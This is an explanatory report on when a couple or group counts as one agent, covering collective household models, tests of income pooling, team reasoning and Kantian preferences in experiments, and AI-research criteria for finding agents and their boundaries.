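The first part is symmetric, because a household with a fixed μ has one utility function. The second is a number for good i multiplied by a number for good j, so these products form a matrix of rank one, which need not be symmetric. Suppose a higher price for childcare weakens Ann's position in the household, and the household buys more beer when her position is weak. The price of childcare then affects beer purchases through her weight, but the price of beer may have no such effect on childcare. Browning and Chiappori (1998), in *Efficient Intra-Household Allocations*, proved that an efficient couple's matrix must be the sum of a symmetric matrix and a matrix of rank one. The rank condition can be tested only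 if the data cover at least five goods, since with fewer goods any demands that satisfy the budget constraint also meet the condition.

When prices barely vary, researchers can instead use distribution factors, which are variables that change μ but affect neither what the partners like nor what they can afford. Bourguignon, Browning and Chiappori (2006) derived the collective model's implications for this case in *Efficient Intra-household Allocations and Distribution Factors*. Distribution factors have no effect on purchases in a unitary household. In a collective household, they affect purchases only through the single number μ, so their effects must be proportional. If one factor raises spending on meat by 2 and lowers spending on beer by 4, another that raises spending on meat by 1 must lower spending on beer by 2.

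### Moving money from fathers to mothers

In a good test of income pooling, who receives the money changes for reasons unrelated to how the couple live. Comparing households in which the wife earns more with households in which she earns less doesn't meet this requirement. A wife with a full-time job has less time to cook and may need different clothes, so her household may buy different things even if the couple pool everything.

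In the late 1970s, Britain replaced tax allowances for children, which mostly raised fathers' take-home pay, with a child benefit normally paid to mothers. Lundberg, Pollak and Wales (1997), in *Do Husbands and Wives Pool Their Resources?*, used the government's Family Expenditure Survey to compare household purchases before and after the change. They looked at clothing because the survey shows who it was for, which it does for few other purchases. After the reform, families spent more on women's and children's clothing relative to men's. If couples had pooled their income, it should have made no difference which parent received the money.

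In a comparison over time, a change in fashion can look like the effect of a policy. *Out of the Wallet and into the Purse* examined the same reform with data on individual households and a wider range of goods. It found shifts in spending on men's clothing, children's clothing and men's tobacco, which suggested that children had gained at men's expense. A later version found no similar shifts among married couples without children, to whom the reform did not apply. This makes fashion a less likely explanation, since it would presumably have affected childless couples too.

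The best evidence on prices comes from Browning and Chiappori's comparison of single people and couples in Canadian spending surveys. They rejected symmetry for couples but not for people living alone. For couples they also rejected income pooling, but they could not reject the weaker condition of symmetry plus a rank-one term. The comparison with single people matters because symmetry can fail for reasons unrelated to household size, such as poor price data or a badly specified equation. Those problems should affect the results for single people too, although the test might miss them if it had less data on single people.

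### A randomised test in Mexico

In 1997 the Mexican government began PROGRESA, a programme of cash grants for poor rural families. It paid mothers in person, on condition that they took young children to health centres, attended courses and kept older children in school. The grant made up about 20 per cent of an average recipient household's income. To evaluate the programme, the government randomly chose 320 of 506 villages to start in June 1998 and made the other 186 wait until late 1999. In *Efficient responses to targeted cash transfers*, Attanasio and Lechene (2013) studied about 14,500 records of households with at most two adults, from surveys in October 1998 and May 1999, when only the first group was receiving money.

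By May 1999, households in the villages with grants were consuming about 16 per cent more than those in the other villages. Richer families normally spend a smaller share of their budget on food, and Attanasio and Lechene had found this pattern in rural Mexico too. Yet food took up 79.5 per cent of spending in villages with grants and 80.0 per cent in those without, a difference well within the margin of error. Attanasio and Lechene argue that the mothers' greater control over the household's money offset the usual effect of having more to spend.

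The grants changed families' mix of foods less than predicted by a unitary model, which treats a household as one agent. The prediction was based on how families in villages without grants changed their diets as they became better off.

| Share of food spending, May 1999 | Without grants | With grants | Actual change | Predicted change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starches | 43.3% | 41.0% | −2.3 | −6.4 |
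| Meat, fish and dairy | 16.0% | 18.5% | +2.5 | +3.8 |
| Fruit and vegetables | 10.6% | 11.5% | +1.0 | +2.9 |

Attanasio and Lechene consider these predictions too imprecise to reject the unitary model, although the 4.1-point gap for starches is more than twice its standard error.

For a sharper test, Attanasio and Lechene needed a second distribution factor. They used the wife's share of the couple's siblings living in the village, assuming that a woman with more relatives nearby has more influence at home. They could identify siblings because the surveys covered everyone in each village and Mexicans have two surnames, the first from their father and the second from their mother. The surveys gave the assumption some support. Women's reported say in household decisions, such as large purchases and taking a child to the doctor, was associated both with having relatively more siblings nearby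 and with living in a village that received grants.

Both factors affected the mix of foods, even among households with the same total food spending, which is evidence against the unitary model. Their effects were also proportional, as the collective model requires. Once Attanasio and Lechene knew a household's spending on one type of food, knowing whether its village received grants did not help them predict its spending on the others. In the journal version, Attanasio and Lechene (2014) report that the collective model predicts the effects of extra income better than a unitary model does.

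The number of a wife's siblings shifted the mix of foods in the same proportions as the courses did, which would be a coincidence if the courses had changed what mothers wanted to buy. Still, the tests only failed to reject the collective model, and most of the changes they used were small, so they could have missed a modest departure from efficiency.

In Burkina Faso, where husbands and wives farm separate plots, Christopher Udry found that households put less labour and manure into the women's plots than into similar plots farmed by men. The households could have grown more in total by spreading both more evenly. Couples may find it easier to agree on what to buy than on who should control the land, since whoever controls it this year may have a stronger bargaining position next year.

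### Two consistent people, one inconsistent couple

A couple can fail GARP, the test that Andreoni and Miller applied to individual givers, even if each partner would pass it alone. Suppose Ann drinks only tea and Ben only coffee, and together they spend 12 a week on these drinks. In the first week tea costs 1 and coffee 2, and Ben has just been paid, so they buy 2 teas and 5 coffees. In the second week tea costs 2 and coffee 1, and Ann has just been paid, so they buy 5 teas and 2 coffees.

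At the first week's prices, the second week's basket would have cost 9, leaving 3 to spare. At the second week's prices, the first week's basket would also have cost 9. A single shopper who behaved like this would have preferred each basket to the other. But Ann always prefers more tea and Ben always prefers more coffee. Each week's purchases were efficient, and only the weight changed between the two weeks.

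Laurens Cherchye, Bram De Rock and Frederic Vermeulen developed a version of the test for such couples in 2007. Roughly, a household passes if its purchases can be divided up in a way that makes both partners consistent. This test is much easier to pass. Two purchases can be enough to show that a household does not have a single utility function, but rejecting the collective model takes at least three purchases and three goods. This is partly why the collective model passes so many tests. Its two sets of preferences and movable weight let it fit many patterns of spending.

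*Gender inequality in expenditure Great Britain 1978 to 2019* (2025) uses household budget data to estimate what share of couples' adult spending goes to women. Like much earlier work, it relies on clothing, because the data record spending on men's and women's clothes separately. People with more to spend generally buy more clothes, so with suitable assumptions about tastes, researchers can infer each partner's total budget from clothing purchases. This measures inequality within the household, which the unitary model ignores, but it doesn't explain why one partner gets more.

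### Affection or bargaining power?

Suppose Ben gets 60 per cent of what the couple spends. He may be in a stronger position, or Ann may be fond of him. To see how these combine, let each partner's overall utility be their own value plus λ times the other's. (If they care about each other's overall utility, one can first solve the loop described earlier.) The couple maximises μ·V(Ann) + (1 − μ)·V(Ben). Collecting terms, the weights on the two own values are

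Ann: μ + (1 − μ)·λ(Ben)
Ben: (1 − μ) + μ·λ(Ann).

If each partner's own value is again the logarithm of their own spending, the couple divides the money in the ratio of these weights. The following three couples therefore spend identically.

| Couple | μ | λ(Ann) | λ(Ben) | Ben's share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two egoists, with Ben in the stronger position | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 60% |
| Equal influence, with Ann fond of Ben | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 60% |
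| Ann decides everything and puts Ben first | 1 | 1.5 | 0 | 60% |

Checking whether a couple chooses efficiently does not show whether they care about each other. Suppose some other plan would give Ann more own value and Ben no less. If they care about each other, both would welcome it, she for her own sake and he for hers. A caring couple that chooses efficiently therefore leaves no such plan available, so its choice is also efficient for two egoists with the same tastes, who could have made it too with a suitable μ.

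This argument assumes that each partner accepts the other's view of what is good for them. If Ann is paternalistic and wants Ben to give up smoking, he could give up cigarettes he would rather have kept, which would be inefficient for two egoists. The fall in spending on men's tobacco in Britain is ambiguous evidence, because fathers might have had less money or mothers might have had more say over whether fathers smoked.

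An outside change in who receives the money is more informative. A lottery decided which Mexican villages got grants first, so the timing did not depend on how fond husbands were of their wives, and the shift in spending is better evidence of a change in influence. But it shows only that the weight on the wife's wishes changed, not how much of the original weight came from affection. Siblings are weaker evidence, because a husband who cares about his wife's relatives might give her wishes more weight when many of them live nearby, even in a unitary household. Attanasio and Lechene concede this possibility but think it unlikely to account for their results, since they compare the two sides of the family and hold total spending fixed.

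Income pooling also does not show that a couple is one agent in any deeper sense. The third couple in the table would pass the test, because Ann decides everything no matter who receives the money. Two egoists who agreed on a 40–60 split years ago and never renegotiated it would pass too.

We could tell some of these couples apart by giving Ann a choice to make alone. If she can take 6 for herself or pass 10 to Ben, the Ann who puts him first passes on the 10, while the egoist and the Ann who is merely fond of him take the 6, because their λ is below 0.6. This works only if whoever receives the benefit keeps it. If it goes into a common pot that the couple will divide 40–60, even the egoist passes on the 10, since 40 per cent of 10 is more than 40 per cent of 6.

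## Shared goals and team reasoning

Ann and Ben rank every outcome identically when both set λ = 1, so one might draw the agent boundary around any group of people who maximise the same function. The Hi-Lo game tests this proposal. Ann and Ben each choose High or Low without talking to each other. They get 2 each if both choose High, 1 each if both choose Low, and nothing if their choices differ.

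An agent who controlled both choices would choose High twice. Ann controls only one of them, and if Ben is going to choose Low, she gets 1 by choosing Low and nothing by choosing High. (Low, Low) is therefore a Nash equilibrium, as is (High, High), even though the players want exactly the same thing. *Collective rationality in interactive decisions* (Colman, Pulford and Rose, 2008) gives the example of a footballer who can pass left or right while a team-mate runs left or right to meet the ball. They are more likely to score on the left, but running left is useless if the pass goes right.

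### Why caring more does not help

Since x and y are equal in every outcome of this game, an altruist's utility, x + λy, is (1 + λ)x. With λ = 1, her payoffs are 4, 2 and 0 instead of 2, 1 and 0, which gives another Hi-Lo game with the same two equilibria. Inequity aversion doesn't change the payoffs, because neither player is ever ahead. If Ann and Ben care about each other's overall utility, the feedback between their utilities multiplies all the payoffs by the same number.

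Game theory does not show that Ann should choose High, because she has a reason to choose it only if she has a reason to expect Ben to, and the same is true of him. If she simply thinks there is a 75 per cent chance that he will, High is worth 1.5 to her and Low 0.25. Colman and colleagues reply that if this argument proved High to be the rational choice, a rational Ben would see that and be certain to choose High, which contradicts her estimate of 75 per cent.

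The reply works for ideal players who know everything about each other's rationality. Ordinary people don't need to know that much, since High is the better choice for anyone who thinks the other player has more than a one-third chance of choosing it. In one experiment that Colman and colleagues cite, almost everyone chose High, but it is hard to say what kind of reasoning leads people to that choice.

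### Asking what we should do

Unlike altruism, which changes what each player wants, team reasoning changes who is doing the reasoning. Ann asks "what should we do?" instead of "what should I do, given what Ben will do?" She finds the combination of actions that is best for the pair and does her part in it. In Hi-Lo that combination is (High, High), so she chooses High. Someone who only values the group's success as if the group were an extra member, like the volunteers in an earlier example, still has to work out what the others will do.

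The idea goes back to philosophical work on utilitarianism by David Hodgson in the 1960s and Donald Regan around 1980, and the best-known versions are by Michael Bacharach and Robert Sugden. For Bacharach, team reasoning begins when a situation makes a person think of herself as one of "us", a change of frame that she does not choose. Because others may not have made this change, she looks for the plan that would be best for the group if each member followed it with probability ω and otherwise acted alone. Suppose that people who act alone in Hi-Lo always choose Low. If the plan is to choose High, both players follow it with probability ω² and get 2 each, and neither follows it with probability (1 − ω)², in which case they get 1 each. This plan is better than a plan to choose Low, which always yields 1 each, if ω is above two thirds.

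In Sugden's account, a team reasoner has a reason to do her part only if she has assurance, meaning grounds to believe that the others also reason as a team and will do theirs. In later work, Sugden gave up the idea that the group has a utility function to maximise and asked instead whether each member benefits from the joint arrangement.

Bacharach's and Sugden's versions of team reasoning can lead to opposite choices in a prisoner's dilemma. Suppose Ann and Ben get 3 each if both cooperate and 1 each if both defect, while a lone defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets nothing. Ann thinks Ben will probably defect. If the group's aim is the largest total, Ann cooperates anyway in Bacharach's version, because her cooperation raises the total from 2 to 5 if Ben defects and from 5 to 6 if he doesn't. In Sugden's version, she defects because she has no assurance that Ben will cooperate. To an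 observer, Bacharach's version can therefore look like strong altruism, and Sugden's like a willingness to cooperate with others who do the same.

Team reasoning could also explain commitment in Sen's sense, since the two doctors who share their medicine may be pursuing a goal that belongs to the pair.

### One goal, different information

Even people who always reason as a team can fail to coordinate if they know different things. Jacob Marschak and Roy Radner studied this problem in *Economic Theory of Teams* (1972). They defined a team as a group whose members share one payoff function but observe different facts and control different actions. A plan for the team gives each member a rule for what to do after each thing that member might observe.

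Suppose Ann and Ben want to meet at one of two sites. Meeting at one site is worth 2 to each of them and meeting at the other is worth 1, and each site is equally likely to be the better one. Only Ann knows which it is, and she can't tell Ben. If he goes to the left site and she goes to the better one, they meet half the time and get 1 each on average. If both always go left, they get 1.5 each on average, so Ann should ignore what she knows. If she could send Ben a message, the average would rise to 2, so the team should be willing to give up as much as 0.5 per member to make that possible.

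Another problem is that team reasoning gives no answer when two plans tie for best, as Colman and colleagues acknowledge. Always going right is exactly as good as always going left, so Ann and Ben need a convention or a conversation. Honeybees use something like a conversation to choose a nesting site. Scouts that have found different sites dance to indicate each site's location and quality, and the swarm settles on one.

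Team theory also explains how the members can get stuck at (Low, Low), which isn't the team's best plan even though neither member can improve on it by changing only her own rule. Radner showed that this cannot happen when the payoff is a smooth, concave function of everyone's actions, because the members can then reach the best plan by separate small adjustments. In Hi-Lo, they can get from (Low, Low) to the best plan only if both switch to High at the same time.

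So the claim that people who maximise the same function are parts of one agent is false if "one agent" means something that picks the best combination of its own actions. Ann and Ben also need a way to settle on one plan, and information good enough to carry it out. (Some formal definitions of an agent use causal structure instead of success at coordinating, and may draw the boundary elsewhere.)

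### What if everyone did that?

The economists Ingela Alger and Jörgen Weibull keep the individual as the one who reasons but change what she values. In their model, Ann gives some weight to what she would get if the other player did the same as she does:

V = (1 − κ)·π(x, y) + κ·π(x, x).

Here π(x, y) is Ann's material payoff when she does x and Ben does y, and κ, between 0 and 1, is her degree of morality. They call such preferences Kantian, after Kant's test of whether one could want everybody to act on the same principle. Ann does not have to believe that Ben will copy her. She can be sure that he will defect and still give weight to what would happen if both cooperated.

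In *Homo Moralis*, Alger and Weibull (2013) arrived at this formula by asking which preferences would survive if people with higher material payoffs became more numerous. When nobody can observe anyone else's preferences, a mixture of selfishness and this kind of morality is evolutionarily stable. The stable κ is the rate at which a rare type of person meets its own kind. If that happens a tenth of the time, κ is 0.1, and if people meet at random, κ is zero.

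The table applies altruism and Kantian morality to the prisoner's dilemma above.

| Ann, Ben | Ann's payoff | With altruism | With Kantian morality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cooperate, cooperate | 3 | 3 + 3λ | 3 |
| Defect, cooperate | 5 | 5 | 5 − 4κ |
| Cooperate, defect | 0 | 5λ | 3κ |
| Defect, defect | 1 | 1 + λ | 1 |

If Ben cooperates, an altruist prefers to cooperate when 3 + 3λ is greater than 5, which means λ is above 2/3. If he defects, she prefers to cooperate when λ is above 1/4. Cooperation is therefore dominant, meaning best whatever Ben does, when λ exceeds 2/3. For a Kantian the thresholds are 1/2 and 1/3, so cooperation is dominant when κ exceeds 1/2. When Ben cooperates, the altruist considers the 3 he would lose if she defected, while the Kantian considers how much less she would get if both defected than if she defected alone, which is 4.

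This assumes that players cannot randomise. If they can, a Kantian with κ = 0.6 facing a cooperator prefers to defect about one time in six, because a copy of her doing the same would sometimes cooperate when she defected. She always cooperates only when κ reaches 2/3, the same threshold as for λ.

Kantian morality and altruism can have different effects in Hi-Lo. If Ben chooses Low, a Kantian Ann gets 1 from Low and 2κ from High, because High would be worth 2 if both chose it. If κ is above 1/2, she chooses High whatever he does, so both choosing Low is no longer an equilibrium. In *Strategic Behavior of Moralists and Altruists*, Alger and Weibull (2017) find more generally that morality can eliminate inefficient equilibria in coordination games, while altruism cannot.

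Alger and Weibull find that either motive can make cooperation harder to sustain when the same two people play repeatedly. Two selfish players of the prisoner's dilemma above can keep cooperating by threatening to defect for ever after any defection, provided they give the next round at least half as much weight as the present one. Two altruists with λ = 0.5 cannot use this threat, because each would respond to a defector by cooperating, which gives a utility of 2.5 rather than 1.5. Yet each is still tempted to defect against a cooperator, which gives 5 rather than 4.5.

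Ann's original choice fits Kantian morality as well as altruism. Suppose she and Ben were equally likely to be the one choosing between keeping 6 and passing 10 to the other. Each would get 5 on average if both always passed the benefit on, and 3 if both always kept it. If Ann expects Ben to keep it, passing it on is worth 5κ to her and keeping it is worth 3, so she passes it on when κ is above 0.6. An observer who saw only this choice could not tell κ = 0.8 from λ = 0.8.

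### Team reasoners or just one step ahead?

The usual rival to team reasoning is level-k reasoning. A level-0 player chooses at random, a level-1 player chooses the best reply to level 0, a level-2 player the best reply to level 1, and so on. In cognitive hierarchy theory, which is closely related, players reply to a mixture of all the lower levels. A level-1 player of Hi-Lo gets 1 on average from High and 0.5 from Low, so she chooses High without thinking about "us". The near-unanimous choice of High therefore doesn't show that anyone reasons as a team.

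Colman and colleagues looked for games in which the group's best outcome is not an equilibrium. In their first experiment, 81 people, mostly students at the University of Leicester, chose among five ways of assigning money to themselves and an anonymous partner. Each person received the money they assigned to themselves plus the money their partner assigned to them. In a story about collecting for charity, one option gave £5 to the chooser and £6 to the partner, and another gave £6 to the chooser and £4 to the partner. If both people chose the first of these, they would get £11 each, and if both chose the second, they would get £10 each. But each person would earn £1 more by choosing the second, whatever the partner did.

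In the charity story, 59 per cent chose the option best for the pair and 35 per cent chose the one best for themselves. In a story about campaigning against a test site for genetically modified crops, the figures were 49 and 36 per cent. In stories about a prize draw and a game of poker, only 23 and 22 per cent chose what was best for the pair, while 54 and 59 per cent chose what was best for themselves. Participants kept the money in every case, so the stories seem to have changed how they thought about the choice, which fits Bacharach's idea of framing.

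But altruism would also explain the charity result. Anyone with λ above 0.5 prefers £5 and £6 to £6 and £4, whatever they expect the partner to do. *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*, a comment on the experiments, makes this objection in general terms. When each person's choice adds a fixed amount to each payoff, researchers can't use the game to tell a team reasoner from someone who wants to help.

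The second experiment avoided such games. The same 81 people played five games with no story attached. Each game offered a team choice (best for the pair if both made it), an equilibrium choice and a third option. In Game 1, each player got £8 if both made the team choice and £6 if both made the equilibrium choice, but someone who expected the partner to make the team choice could get £9 by taking the third option. The last column below gives a level-1 player's choice, calculated from the payoffs.

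| Game | Team choice | Equilibrium choice | Third option | Best against a random partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53% | 15% | 32% | Third option |
| 2 | 57% | 40% | 4% | Equilibrium choice |
| 3 | 56% | 5% | 40% | Team choice or third option |
| 4 | 86% | 7% | 6% | Team choice |
| 5 | 54% | 46% | 0% | Equilibrium choice |

A majority made the team choice in every game, although its lead over the equilibrium choice was statistically clear only in Games 1, 3 and 4. Level-k reasoning alone cannot explain these majorities, because in Games 1, 2 and 5 no level above zero makes the team choice. But it explains the rest of the table well. The people who did not make the team choice mostly did what a level-1 player would do, and the team choice was most popular in Game 4, the only game where level-1 players clearly favour it. *Nash equilibrium, team reasoning and cognitive hierarchy theory*,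 a comment on the experiments, similarly concludes that some subjects were probably team reasoners and others followed cognitive hierarchy theory.

Colman and colleagues also asked participants what they expected their partners to do. Between 76 and 88 per cent of those who made the team choice expected their partners to make it too, as Sugden's requirement of assurance implies. These people knowingly turned down an extra pound, but an altruist with the same expectations would have turned it down too. In Game 1 the extra pound would have cost her partner £3, so a λ above one third is enough for her to refuse it. A λ above one half is enough in all five games. The experiment is good evidence that players were not selfishly best-replying to each other, but much weaker evidence for team reasoning over altruism.

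Alternatively, people may treat their own choice as evidence of what similar people will choose. Someone who expects her partner to mirror her will choose High in Hi-Lo and cooperate in a prisoner's dilemma. Colman, Pulford and Rose (2008) accept in *Team reasoning and collective rationality*, their reply to commentators, that this might explain their results, but object that it fails in simple games where the players must act differently to get the best outcome. Suppose Ann and Ben get 2 each if she goes left and he goes right, 1 each if both go left, and nothing otherwise. Players who expect to be mirrored will both go left and get 1 each, while team reasoners will go separate ways and get 2 each.

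Colman, Pulford and Lawrence (2014), in *Explaining strategic coordination*, add the theory of strong Stackelberg reasoning, in which each player chooses as if the other could foresee the choice and reply to it. This reasoning also leads to High in Hi-Lo, but in Game 1 it leads to the equilibrium choice, which only 15 per cent of players made.

### Matching without a better option

Altruism cannot explain choices in pure coordination games, where the players' payoffs are always equal. Suppose two strangers have to name the same place from a list of three beach resorts and one dull inland town, and they get the same reward whichever place they match on. If each guesses which place appeals most to the other, they will probably both name a resort, but may name different ones. They may both name the town if they instead ask which rule would serve them best as a pair, because it is the only inland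 place on the list.

Bardsley, Mehta and colleagues (2010), in *Explaining Focal Points*, used this sort of difference to test team reasoning against cognitive hierarchy theory. They compared what people choose when they simply pick an option, when they guess what others have picked, and when they try to match a partner. If people coordinate by predicting each other's spontaneous inclinations, their choices when matching should follow the picks and guesses. One of the two experiments strongly supported team reasoning and the other supported cognitive hierarchy theory. People seem capable of both kinds of reasoning, and small features of the task seem to affect which they use.

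### Measuring the Kantian part

Van Leeuwen and Alger (2023), in *Estimating Social Preferences and Kantian Morality in Strategic Interactions*, estimated κ together with Fehr and Schmidt's weights on being behind, α, and ahead, β. Altruism is the special case in which β is positive and α is equally large but negative. The researchers had 136 people at Tilburg University play six prisoner's dilemmas in which one player moved first, six trust games and six ultimatum games, all with different payoffs. Everyone made decisions for both roles, knowing that their actual role would be random, and reported what they expected others to do. The researchers paid them for accurate expectations as well as for their choices.

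Having each participant decide in both roles makes κ measurable. In one trust game, the first player can end the game with 30 points each or trust the second player. The second player then either shares, so that each gets R, or keeps 90 and leaves the first player 10. If Ann is sure that her partner would keep the 90 and she cares only about the final payoffs, R should not affect whether she trusts him, because she doesn't expect either of them to receive it. R does affect the choice of a Kantian who would share if she were second, because she would get R if both players acted as she does. With κ = 0.25 and α = 0, she ends the game when R is 50 and trusts her partner when R is 70.

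Van Leeuwen and Alger left 24 people with extreme estimates out of their main analysis. Among the other 112, the median κ was 0.10. When they sorted people into types, every type had a positive κ. In the two-type version, 62 per cent disliked being either behind or ahead (α = 0.12, β = 0.35) and 38 per cent disliked only being behind (α = 0.18, β = 0). Both types had a κ of 0.10. Adding κ improved the fit about as much as adding reciprocity did, and adding both improved it about twice as much, so κ doesn't seem to be just a measure of reciprocity. The 2024 journal version also describes two or three types, all with some Kantian concern.

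The size of κ is less certain than its sign. Van Leeuwen and Alger assumed in their main estimates that people are indifferent to risk, although 83 per cent of the participants made cautious choices in a separate lottery task. When Van Leeuwen and Alger assumed a common form of risk aversion instead, the fit improved, κ rose to about 0.2, and about two fifths of participants appeared to enjoy being ahead. Team reasoning could also explain part of the estimate. In most of these games, the strategy that would pay Ann best if both players used it is also the one that a pair would choose together, and Van Leeuwen and Alger did not include team reasoning among the models they compared.

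A κ of 0.1 is too small to make cooperation dominant in the prisoner's dilemma above, but it can still lead someone to cooperate with a cooperator. In that case, a member of the larger type gets 3 from cooperating and 0.9 × 5 + 0.1 × 1 − 0.35 × 5 = 2.85 from defecting, so she cooperates. With κ at zero and the same β, she would get 3.25 from defecting, so she would defect. The effect on Hi-Lo is slight. Ann would choose High if she thought there was at least a 30 per cent chance that Ben would, instead of 33 per cent. If she were sure that he would choose Low, she would still choose Low.

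## Formal tests of what counts as one agent

AI researchers often study systems that nobody has divided into agents in advance. A program may have several parts with different purposes, and its safety depends partly on whether it pursues one goal, several or none. Researchers have therefore proposed criteria for finding the agents in a system. The applications to Ann and Ben below are examples made for this report, not published results.

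### Changing the world and watching who adapts

*Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) defines an agent roughly as a system that would change its policy, or rule for choosing actions, if its actions affected the world differently. A profit-maximising firm, for example, would change its prices if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe isn't an agent, because it would stay the same size if the pipe were wider.

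The main example is a mouse on ice that can step left or right to find cheese. It slips the opposite way a quarter of the time, and the cheese is on the right 90 per cent of the time. Stepping right therefore gets it the cheese 70 per cent of the time and stepping left 30 per cent, so it steps right.

1. List the variables, which here are the mouse's step, its final position and whether it gets the cheese. Each has a mechanism that relates it to its causes. The mechanism behind the step is the mouse's policy.
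2. Change one mechanism while holding the others fixed, and let the mouse learn about the change through repeated trials. If the cheese is now usually on the left, the mouse steps left. It also switches if it now slips three quarters of the time.
3. Cut a variable off from everything it affects, and see whether the mouse still adapts to changes in that variable's mechanism. Once its position has no effect on whether it gets the cheese, the mouse ignores how slippery the ice is. It cared about its position only as a means. Getting the cheese affects nothing further in the model, so the mouse cares about that for its own sake.
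4. Cut the mouse's step off from its effects. The mouse stops adapting, so it must have been adapting because of what its steps brought about.
5. Label the step a decision and the cheese a utility. Link every decision to the utilities that it responds to for their own sake, and count each connected cluster as one agent.

Ben makes no decision in Ann's original choice, so this test could find at most one agent there. Suppose each of them can keep a benefit worth 6 or pass one worth 10 to the other, both have a λ of 0.8, and the model contains only their two choices and each person's own value. Ann switches from passing to keeping if the researcher lowers the value of Ben's benefit from 10 to 7, as in the earlier example, or raises the value of her own from 6 to 9. Neither person's own value affects anything else in the model, so Ann responds to both values for their own sake, and so does Ben.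 Their choices therefore belong to one cluster, and the test finds one agent.

This version of the test would count Ann and Ben as one agent even if they hardly cared about each other. With a λ of 0.1, Ann would give Ben a benefit worth 6 to her if it were worth more than 60 to him, and one such response is enough to link them. Hatred would also link them, since with a λ of −0.5 Ann would give up her 6 to make Ben lose more than 12. Two enemies are not one agent in any ordinary sense, so this version of the test can't be right.

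The answer changes if the researcher adds their overall utilities, V(Ann) and V(Ben), as variables that depend on the own values. Cutting Ben's own value off from both of these removes Ann's reason to respond to it, so it is now only a means, like the mouse's position. She responds for its own sake only to V(Ann), and Ben only to V(Ben), which makes two clusters. (The method does not allow loops among these variables. If Ann and Ben care about each other's overall utility, the researcher has to solve the loop first.)

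| Variables besides the two choices | Ann and Ben's attitudes | Agents found |
|---|---|---|
| Own values | Both selfish | 2 |
| Own values | Both λ = 0.8 | 1 |
| Own values | Both λ = −0.5 | 1 |
| Own values and two overall utilities | Any λ | 2 |
| Own values and one shared utility | Both λ = 1 | 1 |

The problem in the last row arises in one of Kenton and colleagues' own examples, in which a robot shares one utility with the person it helps and can learn that person's preferences only by watching. The procedure assigns all the decisions to a single agent. Kenton and colleagues call this incorrect and suggest that a condition on memory might fix it. Someone who remembers her earlier choices can work out her decision rules one after another, whereas each player in Hi-Lo needs to know the other's rule to work out their own. This condition would count Ann and Ben as two agents, but it might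 also count one forgetful person as two.

Kenton and colleagues advise using only variables that one knows how to measure and change, which makes it hard to include both overall utilities. An experimenter can easily change what Ben receives, but not how much Ann cares about him. The easiest version of the test to carry out therefore merges Ann and Ben.

The number of agents in a model also depends on how much detail it includes. In a common design for learning programs, an "actor" chooses actions using a "critic's" estimates of how much reward each action will bring. A model that includes these estimates contains two agents, while a model with only the action, its result and the reward contains one. Kenton and colleagues consider both accurate. Household spending surveys leave out the same kind of detail as the one-agent model.

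### Is the number of agents a matter of choice?

*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) argues that one can't say whether a system is an agent without first choosing a reference frame, a set of commitments about what to count.

1. An agent has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue that goal.
2. An observer can usually draw the boundary in several plausible places. The physicist Niels Bohr gave the example of a person holding a stick, which may count as part of the person or part of the surroundings, depending on what the person is doing with it.
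3. Whether a system is the source of its actions depends on which causal variables the observer includes, as Kenton and colleagues found.
4. An observer can attribute some goal to any system. A broken thermostat that always sets a room to 20 degrees could have the goal of setting it to 20 degrees. To exclude trivial goals, the observer needs a further principle, such as preferring simple explanations.
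5. Whether a system adapts depends on which changes count. A program that always gives the same answer to the same question adapts if any change in its answers counts, but not if only a change in its rule does.
6. Whether something is an agent therefore depends on the observer's commitments.

One observer could treat Ann and Ben as a couple whose goal is the largest total, and another could treat them as two people who each have a λ. When Ann passes the benefit on, the first observer sees a transfer within one agent, and the second sees a gift from one agent to another.

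Abel and colleagues call these commitments arbitrary, which is harder to accept than the rest of their argument. An observer may have to choose a frame, but some frames predict better than others. If Ann's λ is 0.8, for example, an observer who treats her and Ben as one agent would wrongly expect her to give Ben a benefit that he values at only 7. Economists compare frames in the same way when they test whether couples pool their income.

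Abel and colleagues raise this possibility themselves. They cite the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who argued that we should treat a system as an agent when it is useful to do so. They suggest that one could choose frames by how well they predict or explain, but leave open which principles for choosing a frame are defensible. They describe their case as purely philosophical, with no formal definition of a frame and no proof.

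For some couples, prediction may not settle whether they are one agent or two. If Ann and Ben both have a λ of 1, the two frames predict the same choice whenever only one of them acts. The predictions differ in Hi-Lo, where two agents can get stuck on Low and one cannot, but a couple who can talk will seldom get stuck. The best frame also depends on what one wants to predict. Treating Ann and Ben as one agent may be enough to forecast their grocery bill, but not how much each of them will eat.

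### Boundaries that love does not move

Another approach finds the boundaries without asking what anyone wants. In *«Boundaries», Part 1*, Critch (2022) describes a boundary as a layer that physically or cognitively separates a living system from its environment, such as a cell membrane, a person's skin, the fence around a family's yard or a national border. Critch wanted to add boundaries to bargaining theory, which usually assumes that each side has a fixed fallback if talks fail. But people have a dependable fallback only if they have somewhere safe to go, such as their own homes.

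Critch's sequel, *«Boundaries», Part 3a*, gives a formal definition that divides the world at each moment into four parts: the inside of the living system, I; an active boundary, A, which the inside mainly controls; a passive boundary, P, which the environment mainly controls; and the environment, E. Ann's hands and voice belong to A, and her eyes and ears to P. The inside and the boundary must also make decisions that maintain this arrangement.

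With a perfect boundary, the environment influences the inside only through P, and the inside influences the environment only through A. Critch calls any inward leak infiltration and measures it by

mutual information between (I′, A′) and E, given I, A and P,

where the dashes mark the next moment. This is how much knowing the environment would help someone predict what happens next in I and A if they already knew the present state of the inside and the boundary. Critch defines exfiltration, the outward leak, in a similar way. Real boundaries need only keep both leaks small.

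This formula doesn't depend on λ. Suppose Ben is equally likely to be happy or sad, and Ann can find out only by looking at his face. Once we know her state of mind and what she sees, knowing his mood doesn't help us predict what she will do next, so infiltration is zero. This is true whether she doesn't care about him or would give up everything to cheer him up. Her love affects how she responds to what she sees, but she still learns his mood only by seeing his face.

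A wire that carried Ben's mood straight into Ann's brain would produce one bit of infiltration, the amount of information in a fair coin toss. But if a modeller reclassified the wire as a sense organ, infiltration would return to zero. Critch's definition therefore leaves some choice about where the boundary lies, though much less than a definition based on what people want.

Boundaries can also nest. Ann and Ben each have a skin, and if they live together, there may be a fence around both of them, so the household could count as a third living system. This would depend on how they live rather than how they feel about each other, so two flatmates who can't stand each other could qualify, but a devoted couple in different cities would not.

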